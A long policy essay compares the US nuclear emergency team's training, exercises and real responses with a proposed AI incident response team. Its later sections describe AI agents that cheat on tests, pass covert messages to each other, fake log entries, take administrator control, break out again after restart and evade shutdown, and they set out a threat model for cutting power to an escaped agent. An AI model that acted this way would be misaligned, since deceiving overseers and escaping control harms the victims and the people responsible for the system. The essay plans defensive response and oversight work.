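A tabletop exercise can be small and cheap. *10th Civil Support Team Leads Multi-Agency Radiation Response Workshop* (Siemandel, 2026) describes a one-day workshop that the Washington National Guard held with the FBI and state agencies in April 2026. Participants talked through a minor accident and concentrated on who should tell whom. The organisers drew on a 2025 case in which someone damaged a construction gauge containing caesium.

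Other exercises cover one specialised job. Every year the FBI leads Prominent Hunt, in which a task force collects debris after an imaginary nuclear explosion that nobody has claimed. In June 2026 the task force gathered simulated fallout near Colorado Springs, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers, airmen validate readiness during FBI-led nuclear forensics exercise*. NNSA's specialists helped the collectors find the right kind of debris and checked sample quality before further analysis.

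A regional RAP drill covers more of the response. NNSS's *Exercise Updates* (2025) describes Fiery Yucca, a drill held in Albuquerque from 30 July to 1 August 2025. In the scenario, a train hit a truck carrying a very large caesium-137 source, and an explosion released more than a tenth of it. Responders tested the whole notification process and rescued a "driver" from simulated radiation of more than 200 roentgens an hour at one metre, enough to deliver a potentially fatal dose within a few hours. Local hospitals practised treating contaminated patients and calming people who were worried but unhurt.

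The largest exercises also have to include state governments and many federal agencies. According to the Department of Energy, nobody had held a full-scale exercise for a nuclear power plant accident before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NNSA now holds a large exercise on radioactive releases every two or three years.

### Mighty Derringer, 1986

Mighty Derringer, one of the most ambitious early exercises, concerned a terrorist bomb. The National Security Council sponsored the exercise, which was scheduled for 3 to 12 December 1986 (Borg, 1986, *Exercise MIGHTY DERRINGER*). Its sites were Washington, Indianapolis, and the Nevada Test Site, which stood in for a foreign country.

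Smale (1987), a controller from Los Alamos, described the scenario in *Trip Report December 7 to 13 Camp Atterbury Indianapolis Indiana*. Terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices from a developing country and hidden one abroad and the other in the United States. Investigators traced the second device to Indianapolis, where NEST, searching with the FBI, found it in a house. In the version on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the terrorists' leader was called "Gooch", and responders secured the device abroad but failed to stop the second from exploding.

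The controllers acted out only part of this. William Chambers, apparently the same Los Alamos physicist who assembled the Boston search team in 1974, ran the Indianapolis site. In his *"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS*, Chambers (1986) calls it mainly a command post exercise. A few teams did search downtown for a stand-in radioactive source, using hand-held and van-mounted detectors, and the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team carried out its negotiations and assault at full scale.

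In the exercise, a one-kiloton explosion devastated 20 square blocks of Indianapolis at 7 a.m. on 11 December, according to FEMA's *Report on Montrev Indianapolis Terrorist Situation No 3* (1986). According to that afternoon's fictional report, Indiana's governor was asking for a disaster declaration and the Vice President was on his way to see the damage. The organisers also made a fake newscast about the explosion, according to Gizmodo.

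Gizmodo judges the exercise a success but reports that the many agencies involved, with "hundreds and hundreds" of participants, were hard to coordinate. The National Security Archive's *The MIGHTY DERRINGER Nuclear Exercise of 1986* (2012) concludes that the exercise exposed many potential problems in stopping a nuclear plot. An exercise can succeed and still expose such problems, since officials hold it partly to find them before terrorists do.

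The participants quickly recorded what they had learned. Chambers sent in his first report on 19 December, eight days after the imaginary explosion. Smale's followed on 7 January, and in early February Henry (1987) circulated a collection of critiques from Los Alamos, *Comments on MIGHTY DERRINGER*.

### Cobalt Magnet 25

In March 2025, NNSA and the Michigan State Police led an exercise simulating a reactor accident. NNSS's *Exercise Update* (2026) calls it the largest and most complex US exercise so far on managing the effects of a radioactive release. More than 3,000 people took part, from Michigan, Indiana, Ohio, Canada and the federal government. NNSS reports more than 100 organisations and NNSA (2025) reports more than 70 agencies, probably because they counted different things. The previous exercise, in 2022, involved hundreds of people from just over 30 agencies.

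Dozens of organisations had prepared for 18 months and held 12 planning conferences. The scenario began on Friday 14 March with an emergency at the fictional Erie nuclear plant, which planners had based on the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan. Radioactive material escaped on the Monday. On the Tuesday a second release sent a plume in the opposite direction, across Lake Erie and into Ontario, with traces possibly reaching Nova Scotia.

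The second release was an "inject", a development that controllers introduce to make players change their plans. NNSA scheduled injects to the minute, but the players decided how to respond. Snow also unexpectedly followed a day of sunshine and 70 °F (21 °C), which made it harder to fly the aircraft that measure radiation.

The planners wanted a more realistic test than the reactor exercises that FEMA grades, which follow a tight script while the plume is in the air and end soon afterwards. Renno (2024) explains in the *Cobalt Magnet Briefing* that the release would last many hours, and that teams would set out while it was still under way. Their manuals would not cover how to arrange transport and supplies. Laboratories would receive samples "spiked" with a known radioactive substance, so analysts could not blame wrong measurements on an unrealistic scenario.

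The organisers collected more than 1,800 observations and held over 40 follow-up calls. They then sorted the findings that concerned more than one agency:

| Capability | Areas for improvement | Best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | 10 | 7 |
| Coordinating operations | 9 | 10 |
| Environmental response, health and safety | 6 | 5 |
| Communications between responders | 4 | 3 |
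| Public information and warnings | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 28 |

These counts do not measure how serious each problem was. The exercise was deliberately ungraded, and its organisers wrote up the findings, so these are better evidence of what went wrong than of how well NEST would cope with a real accident.

The teams that combined technical data with operational decisions moved fastest. NNSS recommends standard ways of checking data and clearer explanations for officials and the public. It had already reported that agencies needed better procedures for releases that cross a state or national border. Officials need to know what a measurement means for an evacuation and whether the authority across the border is using the same measurement.

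Many of the agencies had never exercised together before, and NNSS concludes that relationships keep people prepared as much as plans do. This is plausible, but people change jobs, which is one reason NNSS wants regular training and mentoring. A year later, a Michigan emergency manager told ASTHO, an association of state health officials, that coordination in complex emergencies takes intensive planning and sustained participation in exercises.

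### Disruption and recovery

In *Response to and Recovery from Nuclear Incidents* (2024), the National Academies criticised the wider US system of radiological exercises. Their committee found that exercises had become less frequent, and that local ones tended to practise individual skills, such as reading instruments, and rarely tested how the whole response would work together.

The committee also found that exercises rarely included the further disruptions likely in a real emergency or the problems of recovery. Local authorities often have plans to evacuate a neighbourhood's residents but not to bring them home. Federal, state and local authorities still do not agree on how clean a contaminated area must be before people return.

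The committee recommended that FEMA revive a full programme of exercises. Planners should add unscheduled crises, so that senior officials have to handle several emergencies at once. The governors and mayors who would make the decisions in a real emergency should take part themselves.

NNSA's recent exercises do better than this on recovery. The Cobalt Magnet plans included a separate recovery workshop two months later, led by the Environmental Protection Agency, which would use the laboratories' results from the spiked samples. At Fiery Yucca, participants worked on relocating residents, reopening roads and railways, and managing nearby cattle farms. But the Cobalt Magnet workshop was already planned by March 2024, so it should probably not count as a response to the committee. A workshop held after the field teams have gone home also puts less pressure on officials than having to decide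 on residents' return during the exercise.

### Practice at public events

Exercises are occasional, but RAP teams regularly work at public events, where they look for radioactive material that should not be there. The Department of Homeland Security rates the security needs of major events, and the FBI or Secret Service may then ask RAP for help.

A RAP scientist at Livermore explains the method in Tech Briefs' *The Hidden Fight Against Radiological and Nuclear Threats*. Months before a large event, an advance group may walk through the empty stadium with detectors in backpacks and drive around the nearby streets. The group records the natural background radiation and identifies harmless sources, such as hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material. If a detector reacts near one of those hospitals during the event, the team can quickly rule out the reading as a threat. Teams work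 around the clock during the event.

This is close to what team members would do in a search for a stolen radioactive source. They carry the same equipment, send readings to a command post and work with the police, but usually find nothing dangerous. They also learn which alarms to ignore, which they could not learn in a classroom with a single test source.

They got a lot of this practice in the summer of 2026. Besides the World Cup, NNSA lists three large events in Washington: a UFC fight night near the White House, the Independence Day celebration on the National Mall, and a motor race. These were in addition to NEST's usual work at events such as the Super Bowl and the Boston Marathon.

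Event work keeps NEST's search skills fresh, but it does not give teams practice in mapping a plume, treating a radiation injury or taking apart a bomb. DOE also postponed some of NEST's training in the same fiscal year, so a busy summer could have left RAP's search teams in excellent practice while other skills faded.

### What AI responders could learn once

NEST can train people every few years partly because the physics stays the same, unlike AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 11 times between two of the National Guard's 18-month evaluations, and about 22 times before a student could return to CTOS for a refresher.

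Much of a responder's knowledge remains useful when a new leading model comes out, because much of the work is computer forensics and emergency management, which change slowly. A responder can learn once how to copy a disk without altering it, record who has handled the evidence, and interview an engineer who may be worried about losing their job. Short refreshers would be enough to maintain these skills.

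The team would need to study more often what agents can do and how they try to avoid detection, because between May and July 2026 OpenAI's agents changed how they left messages for each other. It would also have to keep up with changes to each developer's logging tools, internal services and duty contacts.

The nuclear training cycle therefore only partly suits AI response. AI responders could take a long initial course and requalify in basic forensics every two or three years, but they would also need short sessions on new models every month or two.

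### A draft task list for AI

A shared list of tasks would be easier to adapt to AI response than the nuclear teams' training timetable, because it can separate lasting skills from those that need frequent renewal. The list below is an invented example based on what went wrong in the 2026 incidents.

| Task | How an examiner could test it | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a victim's call and alert the developers | Play a company that knows only that an unknown agent has entered its systems | Every year |
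| Copy a compromised server's memory and storage | Check that the copies are complete, and that the responder copied the memory before cutting the power | Every two years |
| Trace a stolen log-in key | Give several agents the same key and ask which one used it | Every year |
| Notice missing transcripts | Withhold some of the set | Every two years |
| Find faked log entries | Plant some, using methods that recent agents have used | With each new generation of models |
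| Check an AI analyst's report | Insert false claims and leave out an important finding | Whenever the team adopts a new analyst model |
| Advise on which models and services to pause | Compare the advice with a full map of the system's connections | Every six months, for each developer |
| Judge whether agents can restart | Replay an incident against repaired controls, with one fault left in | Every year |
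| Brief an official who is not a specialist | Ask the official afterwards what decision is needed and why | Every year |

No one would need to pass all nine. Examiners could test the team as a group, as the National Guard does, and make sure that at least two members could do each job.

The examiner must also decide what counts as passing. Take the test for missing transcripts, with METR's method of tracing 100 randomly chosen messages. Suppose an examiner withholds the transcripts behind 5% of the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of those messages is:

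0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A team that uses this method will almost certainly notice the gap. If the examiner hides only 1%, the chance of missing it rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Failing a team for missing such a small gap would be unfair unless the task required a larger sample.

### From tabletop exercises to staged incidents

CISA ran tabletop exercises on AI incidents in June and September 2024. Egan and colleagues recommend holding them regularly with government agencies, companies and non-profit groups. They also recommend having AI companies help update CISA's response playbooks, and reviewing incidents afterwards for lessons.

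Tabletop exercises suit decisions that depend on judgement. An organiser could give participants an alert like the one OpenAI's on-call staff received on 27 June 2026 and ask whether to stop the test. The organiser could also tell half of them that another team had seen agents using an improvised message board in May. If only that half voted to stop, the participants would see how much the decision had depended on that information reaching the right people.

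In a discussion exercise, everyone can assume that the logs exist. A participant who says "we would search our records for the key" has not shown whether the company can do this, how long the search would take, or who would have to approve it on a weekend.

A staged incident would test those assumptions. A developer could copy part of its research network, disconnect the copy from everything else, and fill it with records of an invented attack. The organisers would plant the evidence, much as laboratories add known substances to test samples, so they would know the right answers in advance. Someone playing a victim would call with one stolen key and a few internet addresses. The team would have to identify the developer, obtain the transcripts, notice that some were false, and find a second victim who had not called.

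Controllers could add injects while the team worked, such as an agent taking administrator control or a second developer reporting the same key. On the last day, the developer's chief executive could ask to restart, with a commercial deadline approaching. The exercise should include that decision rather than leave it for a later workshop, because the July response failed during recovery, when the test resumed on the 7th.

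An AI exercise could follow the cheaper compromise used in Mighty Derringer, whose organisers staged the search and the assault and left most of the rest to people at command posts. It could stage only the search for records and leave senior officials to talk through the remainder. With each company's consent, an organiser could plant a harmless marker in one frontier developer's logs, call every developer's duty desk to ask about it, and time the answers. The drill would give the companies practice in comparing records, which took so long in July 2026.

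Live agents would make a staged incident more realistic but also more dangerous. Anthropic's misconfigured simulations have already let models reach real organisations. Organisers should start with recorded or scripted agents, and use live ones only on machines with no physical connection to the outside. DOE's rules on hazardous training would suit these exercises well. They require organisers to limit the danger to what the exercise needs, warn people's managers beforehand, and have the responsible official attend.

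Organisers would need to prepare AI exercises in much less time than the 18 months Cobalt Magnet took, because the leading model would keep changing. They could prepare the network, the victims and the rules once, then choose the model in the last few weeks. They would also need to report sooner. The international report on Cobalt Magnet appeared seven months after the exercise, long enough for the leading model to change four times. Chambers's eight days would be a better target for a first report, even if the full analysis took longer.

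### Model testing as regular practice

Developers and outside groups test AI models year-round, so testing could give AI responders the kind of steady practice that NEST gets at public events. Running a set of questions and recording the score would teach them little about emergencies, so they would need access to the agents' transcripts and network logs, and would have to work out why anything unusual had happened.

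An AI response team could copy NEST's stadium method fairly directly. Before a large test, the team would record how the model normally used its tools and which odd-looking actions were harmless. During the test, it would investigate anything that didn't fit that record. The alert of 27 June was a chance to do this. People who had followed up dozens of similar alerts might have taken it more seriously, or they might have become used to false alarms and dismissed it. Some alerts should therefore be planted to check that the team still follows them up.

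AI testing could give a response team better practice than public events give RAP teams. RAP teams rarely find a real threat in a crowd, but agents regularly cheat during tests and sometimes break rules, so the team would learn from real misbehaviour while most of it was still minor.

Regular access would be harder for an AI team to get. RAP works at stadiums when the FBI or the Secret Service asks it to, and big events happen every year. To watch a developer's tests, an AI team would need the developer's permission or a law requiring access. It would need access to several companies to avoid becoming expert in only one. It would also have to rotate its members, since people who spend every week with a developer's engineers may find it harder to tell them to stop.

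Even with good access, testing would not cover the parts of a response that involve outsiders, such as calming a victim, warning a foreign government or resisting a chief executive who wants to restart. Responders would still have to practise those in exercises, just as the stadium teams need Cobalt Magnet to practise with a plume.

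## How the teams have performed in real emergencies

NEST's teams have mapped real releases of radioactive material and examined damaged US weapons, but no public account describes them finding a terrorist's nuclear bomb. Their record is therefore much better evidence of how they perform the first two tasks than of whether they could find a bomb. Three responses, in 1978, 1980 and 2011, illustrate this.

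### Cosmos 954

In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite that tracked ships by radar and ran on a small nuclear reactor. According to *Operation Morning Light* (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018), the United States first learned of trouble with the satellite on 7 November. The National Security Council set up a working group on 19 December, and specialists at Livermore calculated when and where the satellite might fall. By 22 January 1978 NEST had loaded its equipment onto four military transport aircraft, and its members could leave at two hours' notice.

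Canada learned of the danger on 19 January, and many of its agencies had less than a day's notice. On 24 January the satellite broke up over the Northwest Territories and scattered debris along about 800 km of frozen wilderness. NEST reached Canada that day, at about the same time as Canadian scientists reached the base in Edmonton. The Americans had been preparing for seven weeks, so they already had their re-entry calculations, their detectors and vans full of computers.

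At the peak, two weeks into the search, 120 US specialists were working alongside Canadian soldiers and scientists. Transport aircraft with gamma-ray detectors flew back and forth about 300 m above the ground, and helicopters took recovery teams to places where the readings jumped. The aircraft had covered the whole search area once by 28 January, but the analysts fell behind because each hour of flight data took four hours of computer time to process.

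The first find came from a detector that Canadian scientists had designed for geological surveys, not from NEST, according to the Geological Survey of Canada's *Operation Morning Light* (1978). A US aircraft designed to detect nuclear explosions found nothing. Two travellers with a dog sled found the most famous piece of debris by chance, in river ice that the search aircraft had already flown over.

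The searchers recovered 66 kg of wreckage, including fragments radioactive enough to kill someone who held one for two hours. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) claims in a fact sheet that the team recovered more than 90% of the reactor's radioactive material. This is hard to accept, because it also says there that the core disintegrated and that nobody could collect the microscopic particles. Canadian and US experts judged the remaining health risk minimal. The teams had removed the most dangerous pieces they could find and measured enough of the rest to support that judgement.

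Prior planning and laboratory expertise mattered most in this response. The best evidence is an internal report by the Canadian military, which had no obvious reason to flatter the Americans. The report found that the work became less efficient after the US specialists left in March, because Canada was short of civilian scientists and those who came rarely returned. It recommended a way to call up experts from industry and universities, similar to the NEST model. It also criticised the chain of command, because civilian scientists reported straight to their headquarters in Ottawa while military reports went through Winnipeg first, which delayed decisions.

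### Harvey's casino

On 26 August 1980, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a large bomb in Harvey's casino, near Lake Tahoe in Nevada, with a demand for $3 million. Bomb technicians from the FBI, the military and NEST studied it for more than 30 hours. They evacuated the casino and the surrounding buildings, then tried to disable the bomb by remote control, but it exploded and demolished a large part of the casino.

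Tilden and Boyd call it easily the most complex homemade bomb anyone had found in the United States, and blame the tools of the time. NEST's leaders realised that a terrorist might protect a nuclear bomb just as elaborately, and improved the team's equipment for examining and disabling devices.

The bomb contained no nuclear material, so the case did not test NEST's radiation detectors or its weapons designers. It is still the closest thing in the public record to a test of whether NEST could disable an unfamiliar and sophisticated bomb, and the attempt failed. The responders had the right people and more than a day to think, but their equipment was not good enough. Evacuation limited the harm, but clearing the surrounding buildings would have done little against a nuclear explosion.

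One failure 46 years ago is poor evidence of how NEST would perform today, but no public account describes a later success against a comparable device.

NEST's weapon-accident specialists did better three weeks after the casino explosion, when leaking fuel blew up in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw a nine-megaton warhead into a ditch. A military bomb squad had dug under the warhead and planned to pull it out with a chain, but the specialists insisted on X-raying it first. They improvised with a radioactive source in a lead box, which they opened from a distance with a cord, and the image confirmed that the warhead was safe to move.

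The laboratory scientists at Damascus knew the weapon's design, which made up for their crude equipment. Damascus was the last of more than 30 serious accidents with US nuclear weapons. A scientist who was 25 at the time would now be 71, so today's team has probably learned the job almost entirely from training.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its reactors began to release radioactive material. The State Department and the US military wanted to know how to protect Americans there. NEST's own aircraft could not fly that far, so its staff installed their measuring equipment on US military aircraft already in Japan and taught the pilots to fly a survey.

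Other teams took measurements on the ground. R&D World's *Argonne team helps map Fukushima radiation release* (2011) reports that several RAP members from Argonne National Laboratory flew out in late March to relieve colleagues who had been working around the clock. The teams took hundreds of readings and collected soil samples, mostly between 20 and 80 km from the plant.

The teams had trained to divide an area into a grid and sample it at regular intervals. Mountains, forests and earthquake damage made that impossible, so they often had to sample along roads. Roadside samples can mislead because radioactive material may collect in ditches, as one of the Argonne scientists explained. The teams also needed soil that had been undisturbed since the accident, which was harder to find because it was rice-planting season. Aerial surveys helped cover the ground they could not reach on foot.

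Tilden and Boyd write that NEST gave the US embassy, American commanders and the Japanese government the earliest and most comprehensive picture of the release, and that its dose estimates informed Japanese authorities' decisions. Both worked for NNSA, and they do not explain which decisions would have been different without NEST. But other scientists could return to the same places and check the measurements, which is a better test than is possible for a search for a bomb that may not exist.

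The response in Japan depended on the teams' equipment, expertise and ability to improvise. The teams could move their detectors to unfamiliar aircraft and change their sampling method because they understood what the measurements were for. Before leaving, they trained Japanese and US military personnel and gave them several detectors.

### Hoaxes and false alarms

Tilden and Boyd describe individual nuclear threats but do not give a total. These are the main cases in their account after the Boston hoax of 1974:

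| Year | Threat or alarm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A letter demanded $30 million and threatened New York with a nuclear bomb | Nobody collected the ransom or wrote again |
| 1975 | An extortionist threatened the Union Oil Company | NEST searched its offices and found no bomb; the FBI caught the writer |
| 1979 | A letter claimed that its writer had stolen uranium from a plant in North Carolina | The theft was real; police arrested an employee and recovered the uranium |
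| 2001 | A CIA source reported that terrorists might have taken a Russian nuclear weapon to New York | Searchers found nothing in almost four years |
| 2005 | A shipping container set off a radiation alarm in Sri Lanka | The cause was a discarded commercial source |

The Boston letter and the four hoaxes that Larson counts between 1970 and 1973 bring the total to ten cases, none of which involved a nuclear bomb. Ten is a minimum, because the government keeps much of this work secret. According to the National Security Archive, NEST's specialists also often concluded from the threatening message alone that no team needed to go.

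Some of these cases were not hoaxes. The North Carolina thief did have the uranium, though it was low-enriched, the kind used in power plants. The Sri Lankan alarm had detected a real radioactive source, and the CIA's report was a mistake.

False alarms can be expensive. In the New York search, NEST and the FBI at first worked around the clock. They drove vans with radiation detectors past more than 900 places, such as warehouses and storage units, and started over when they finished the list. If a van picked up an unusual reading, a second van with a more precise detector took another measurement and sent it to the national laboratories, so the scientists did not have to study every hospital and granite building in the city.

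The Sri Lankan container had left port before anyone could explain the alarm, and as many as six ships might have been carrying it. The most likely container was on its way to Mumbai, where Indian officials inspected it and declared it clean. NEST teams then boarded one ship before it reached Hamburg and two more off the US East Coast, and found nothing. David Hoagland, who coordinated the searches, recalled that nobody felt relieved, because "the source was still out there." American officials persuaded India to recheck the first container with more suitable equipment, and the inspectors found the source.

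### What an empty search proves

The New York search is good evidence that NEST can keep people and vans working in a city for years. It is very weak evidence about whether they would have found a weapon, because if there was never a bomb there, the team would have found nothing however good or bad its detectors were.

Aerial surveys are a better test of the equipment, because cities contain real radioactive sources. In 2005 DOE helicopters surveyed New York for its police department, at a cost of about $800,000. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) reports that the survey found more than 80 places with unexplained sources. Most of the sources were medical, but one was radium that an old industrial plant had left in the soil of a park, and the police were able to protect the public from it. Yet NNSA told GAO that the probability of finding a weak or heavily shielded source from the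 air was "very low", and a terrorist would have good reason to use shielding.

Exercises can test whether the team can find a device, but only if the organisers make them realistic. Charles Beers, the DOE official in charge of a large 1994 exercise called Mirage Gold, complained that it had been designed to produce "unrealistic success".

Even a few real successes would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose NEST had faced ten terrorist devices and disabled them all. A team that succeeds only 74% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a run:

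0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%

The public record contains no such cases at all, so it cannot support any estimate of NEST's success rate against a nuclear bomb.

The evidence is much stronger for NEST's public-health work, although its supporters can overstate it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a helicopter was measuring radiation around the plant less than 12 hours after the reactor failed. Tilden and Boyd credit DOE's measurements with persuading officials not to order a general evacuation, and argue that this "demonstrably saved American lives", since people die in large evacuations. The speed of the response is well established, but the claim about lives saved is only plausible, because it depends on what would have happened in an evacuation that never took place.

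### Official reviews

In 2006 GAO reported that DOE's emergency response work involved about 950 scientists, engineers and technicians, and had included about 30 search missions in the previous fiscal year. GAO was most worried about two sites, the Remote Sensing Laboratories at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. DOE gave them its lowest level of physical security because it believed other sites could quickly replace them.

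GAO disagreed because the two laboratories had DOE's only aircraft for measuring contamination and its best-trained teams for managing a large release. DOE had no plan for losing both sites and had never practised working without them.

NNSA "categorically" rejected the criticism of its security. It replied that two senior managers had approved the arrangements and that the air bases had their own protection. However, GAO's staff had entered the bases several times with little scrutiny of their identification. GAO raised the issue again in testimony to Congress. NNSA then reviewed the issue twice and concluded that security was adequate and that spreading the teams more widely would not be cost-effective. GAO had recommended only that NNSA review the problem, and it now lists that recommendation as implemented.

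The criticism of aerial surveys led to more visible changes. New York was the only major city with a full survey, and neither DOE nor the Department of Homeland Security considered surveys its job. In 2008 the two departments began a pilot project in Chicago to fit detectors to state-owned helicopters, and offered training in New York, Washington and Los Angeles.

DOE's own inspectors had tested performance more directly. They reported in April 2006 that RAP teams could not quickly advise state and local officials on whether to evacuate people. Some teams also refused to search for a device until someone had removed all risk from explosives, and their leaders had no clear guidance on how much danger to accept. The 2026 order makes the NEST Director responsible for deciding that. The difficulty in advising officials may have persisted, since the organisers of Cobalt Magnet were still asking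 for clearer explanations to officials in 2025.

GAO also doubted that DOE could fall back on borrowed aircraft. DOE officials expected other agencies to need their own helicopters in an emergency, and DOE had no spare detectors of the right type. Five years later, NEST used borrowed aircraft at Fukushima. The military had asked for the measurements, so it had a reason to help, and NEST still had its equipment. The response showed that borrowing aircraft could work, but not that it would work after an attack on the laboratories.

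According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the governors, mayors and local emergency services who depend on NEST have the main responsibility for protecting the public, but some of the expertise they need in a nuclear emergency "can come only from federal resources." The committee found that training and response capabilities had stagnated over the previous decade because of insufficient funding and planning, and warned that a major incident would inevitably require more skilled teams than RAP and its counterparts could supply.

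The committee pointed to one partial remedy, a FEMA programme that trains radiation experts to advise state and local officials. The committee also recommended more money for managing the effects of a nuclear incident. DOE has since requested a larger NEST budget for 2027.

### Calls, false alarms and missed warnings in AI

Wendin Smith, who was running NEST in 2024, told NPR's Geoff Brumfiel that about once a week NEST sent a team to an unexplained event or took a question from a local responder. Frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 AI incidents between July and October 2026, or nearly two a week. Some of those incidents had happened months earlier, and companies may not have noticed or disclosed others, so the true rate could be quite different. But an AI response team that also took questions and near-misses would probably get at least as many calls as NEST.

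Most calls should not lead to a visit. In one recent case, police found a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park and called in a NEST team, which traced it to a medical patient who had urinated there. An AI team would also get false alarms, such as a victim mistaking an ordinary criminal's script for an AI agent.

An invented example shows what these calls might cost. Suppose the team receives 100 calls a year. Two people settle 80 of them from their desks in half a day each, and two people spend three days visiting each of the other 20:

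(80 × 2 × 0.5) + (20 × 2 × 3) = 200 working days

This is roughly one full-time job. Sending eight people for three days to every call would take 2,400 working days, or about eleven full-time jobs. The New York search filtered in the same way, with a simple first check for everything and specialists for what remained.

The developer's costs could be much higher if the team asked it to stop a large training run each time, and developers would soon become reluctant to call. The team should therefore be able to recommend smaller steps, such as cutting one group of agents off from the internet while the team checks their records.

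A false all-clear could do more damage than a false alarm. In the Sri Lankan case, officials spent days chasing ships because inspectors using unsuitable equipment had cleared the container they were looking for. A developer might likewise report that a victim's stolen key was not in its logs after searching only some of them. The response team should ask which records the company searched, and check that the same search can find an entry known to be there.

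Cosmos 954 also shows the value of early warning. The United States had about seven weeks to prepare, because it could track the Soviet satellite without Soviet help. OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but nobody outside the company could have seen this activity. An AI crisis response team could use that sort of warning only if developers told it about near-misses.

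### Building a better record

Frequent minor incidents would give an AI team a long series of cases in which somebody eventually learns the answer, which NEST's bomb searchers have never had. For each case, the team could record how long it took to identify the developer, how many victims it missed, and whether the agents broke out again after a restart. It should write down its advice before anyone knows the outcome, so that nobody can later remember the advice as better than it was.

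A long record would support much firmer conclusions than ten successes. If the team gave correct advice in 100 similar cases in a row, its true success rate would probably be at least 97%, because a team with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of such a run:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At one case a week, this would take about two years. The leading AI model would change about 15 times in that period at the pace Epoch AI measured, so the early cases might provide little evidence about the latest models. The team would have to give more weight to recent cases and accept more uncertainty.

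A government could also test whether the team makes a difference by sending it to a randomly chosen half of minor incidents and letting developers handle the rest alone. If the team ended incidents sooner or found more victims than developers did alone, that would be good evidence for keeping it. Running the same experiment with nuclear bomb threats would be irresponsible.

Success in minor cases would not guarantee success in a severe one. The technicians at Harvey's casino faced a bomb far more complex than any they had seen. An AI team could have excellent average results because most of its cases were easy, so it should report separately on cases in which agents hid their actions, took administrator control or reached several organisations.

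An AI response team's record would also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. A month without calls could mean that AI agents had behaved well or that they had escaped detection, much as a search in New York that found nothing could mean that there was no bomb or that the searchers had missed it. Planting test incidents, as in a staged exercise, would help to tell which was true.

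## Who could run an AI version, and with what powers

NEST's scientists mostly give advice, but they are backed by laws on nuclear material that Congress passed before the team existed. An AI team could recruit equally good people, but without similar laws nobody would have to let it in, show it logs or act on its recommendations.

### The law behind NEST

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls nuclear material and the knowledge needed to make weapons from it. A company needs a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium, and no private person may own a nuclear weapon. The government also reads the act as restricting weapon design information from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone hiding a nuclear device is therefore already breaking federal law, and the FBI can act before the device hurts anybody.

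The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security take control of certain DOE and Environmental Protection Agency units in a terrorist attack, a major disaster or another emergency. These units deal with nuclear and radiological emergencies and normally work for their own agencies. The act calls them the Nuclear Incident Response Team, a legal label that is separate from the similarly named crisis staff that the NEST Director can activate.

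Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, which George W. Bush signed in 2003, made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating the federal response to major domestic incidents. It left criminal investigations of terrorism to the Attorney General, which in practice means the FBI.

DOE can close off private or state land at the scene of an accident by creating a National Security Area, which puts the land under DOE's control for as long as the emergency requires. It can do this only to protect classified information or its own material and equipment, so it could not close off a private laboratory just to let DOE scientists inspect it.

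### What Washington can order an AI developer to do

AI developers own their models and records, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In November 2025, AI companies shared information with the federal government only voluntarily, according to Egan and colleagues. The safety controls and outside audits that leading companies agreed on with President Trump in September 2026 are also voluntary.

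If investigators suspect a crime, the FBI can ask a court for a warrant to seize a developer's records. But when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without anyone telling it to, it may be unclear who has committed a crime. A warrant also can't make the developer's engineers willing to help.

Egan and colleagues reviewed the government's emergency powers, and each of the main ones would be awkward to use. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Critics objected that he was stretching a defence law to regulate industry in peacetime, and the Trump administration ended the policy in January 2025. The act lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed it a month later.

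The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to threats that come wholly or mostly from abroad. It might help against a foreign group that had stolen a model, but it would be a poor fit for an American company that had lost control of its own agents.

CISA can issue emergency directives with deadlines of hours or days. In 2024 it gave federal agencies two days to disconnect networking software with a serious flaw. It could presumably order those agencies to stop using a dangerous AI model. But its directives bind only civilian federal agencies and companies that run systems for them, so it could not order a developer to shut down its own research.

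### Why cutting the power is a weak fallback

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could count on lawfully cutting its electricity fast enough.

They describe a ladder of six responses, from the most precise to the crudest:

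1. The developer or the company using the model detects what the agent is doing.
2. The developer or a cloud provider disconnects it from the network and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The government compels network companies to disconnect the facility.
6. A utility, grid operator or government agency cuts the electricity.

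Companies can take the first four steps voluntarily, and in July 2026 OpenAI contained its agents with the first three. The last two matter when a company can't or won't act, or when people can't agree quickly enough that the agent is out of control. A capable agent might cause that disagreement by giving its operators false logs.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent is faking its logs. The original developer can't help because it has no control over the adapted version or the computers running it.

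To cut the power in a case like this, responders would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be in many more places, and those places are smaller and less visible. Even if responders cut the power, the machines might stay on. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

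According to the paper, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. The paper also acknowledges that no shutdown order would help against an agent that could move to new machines faster than officials could find it.

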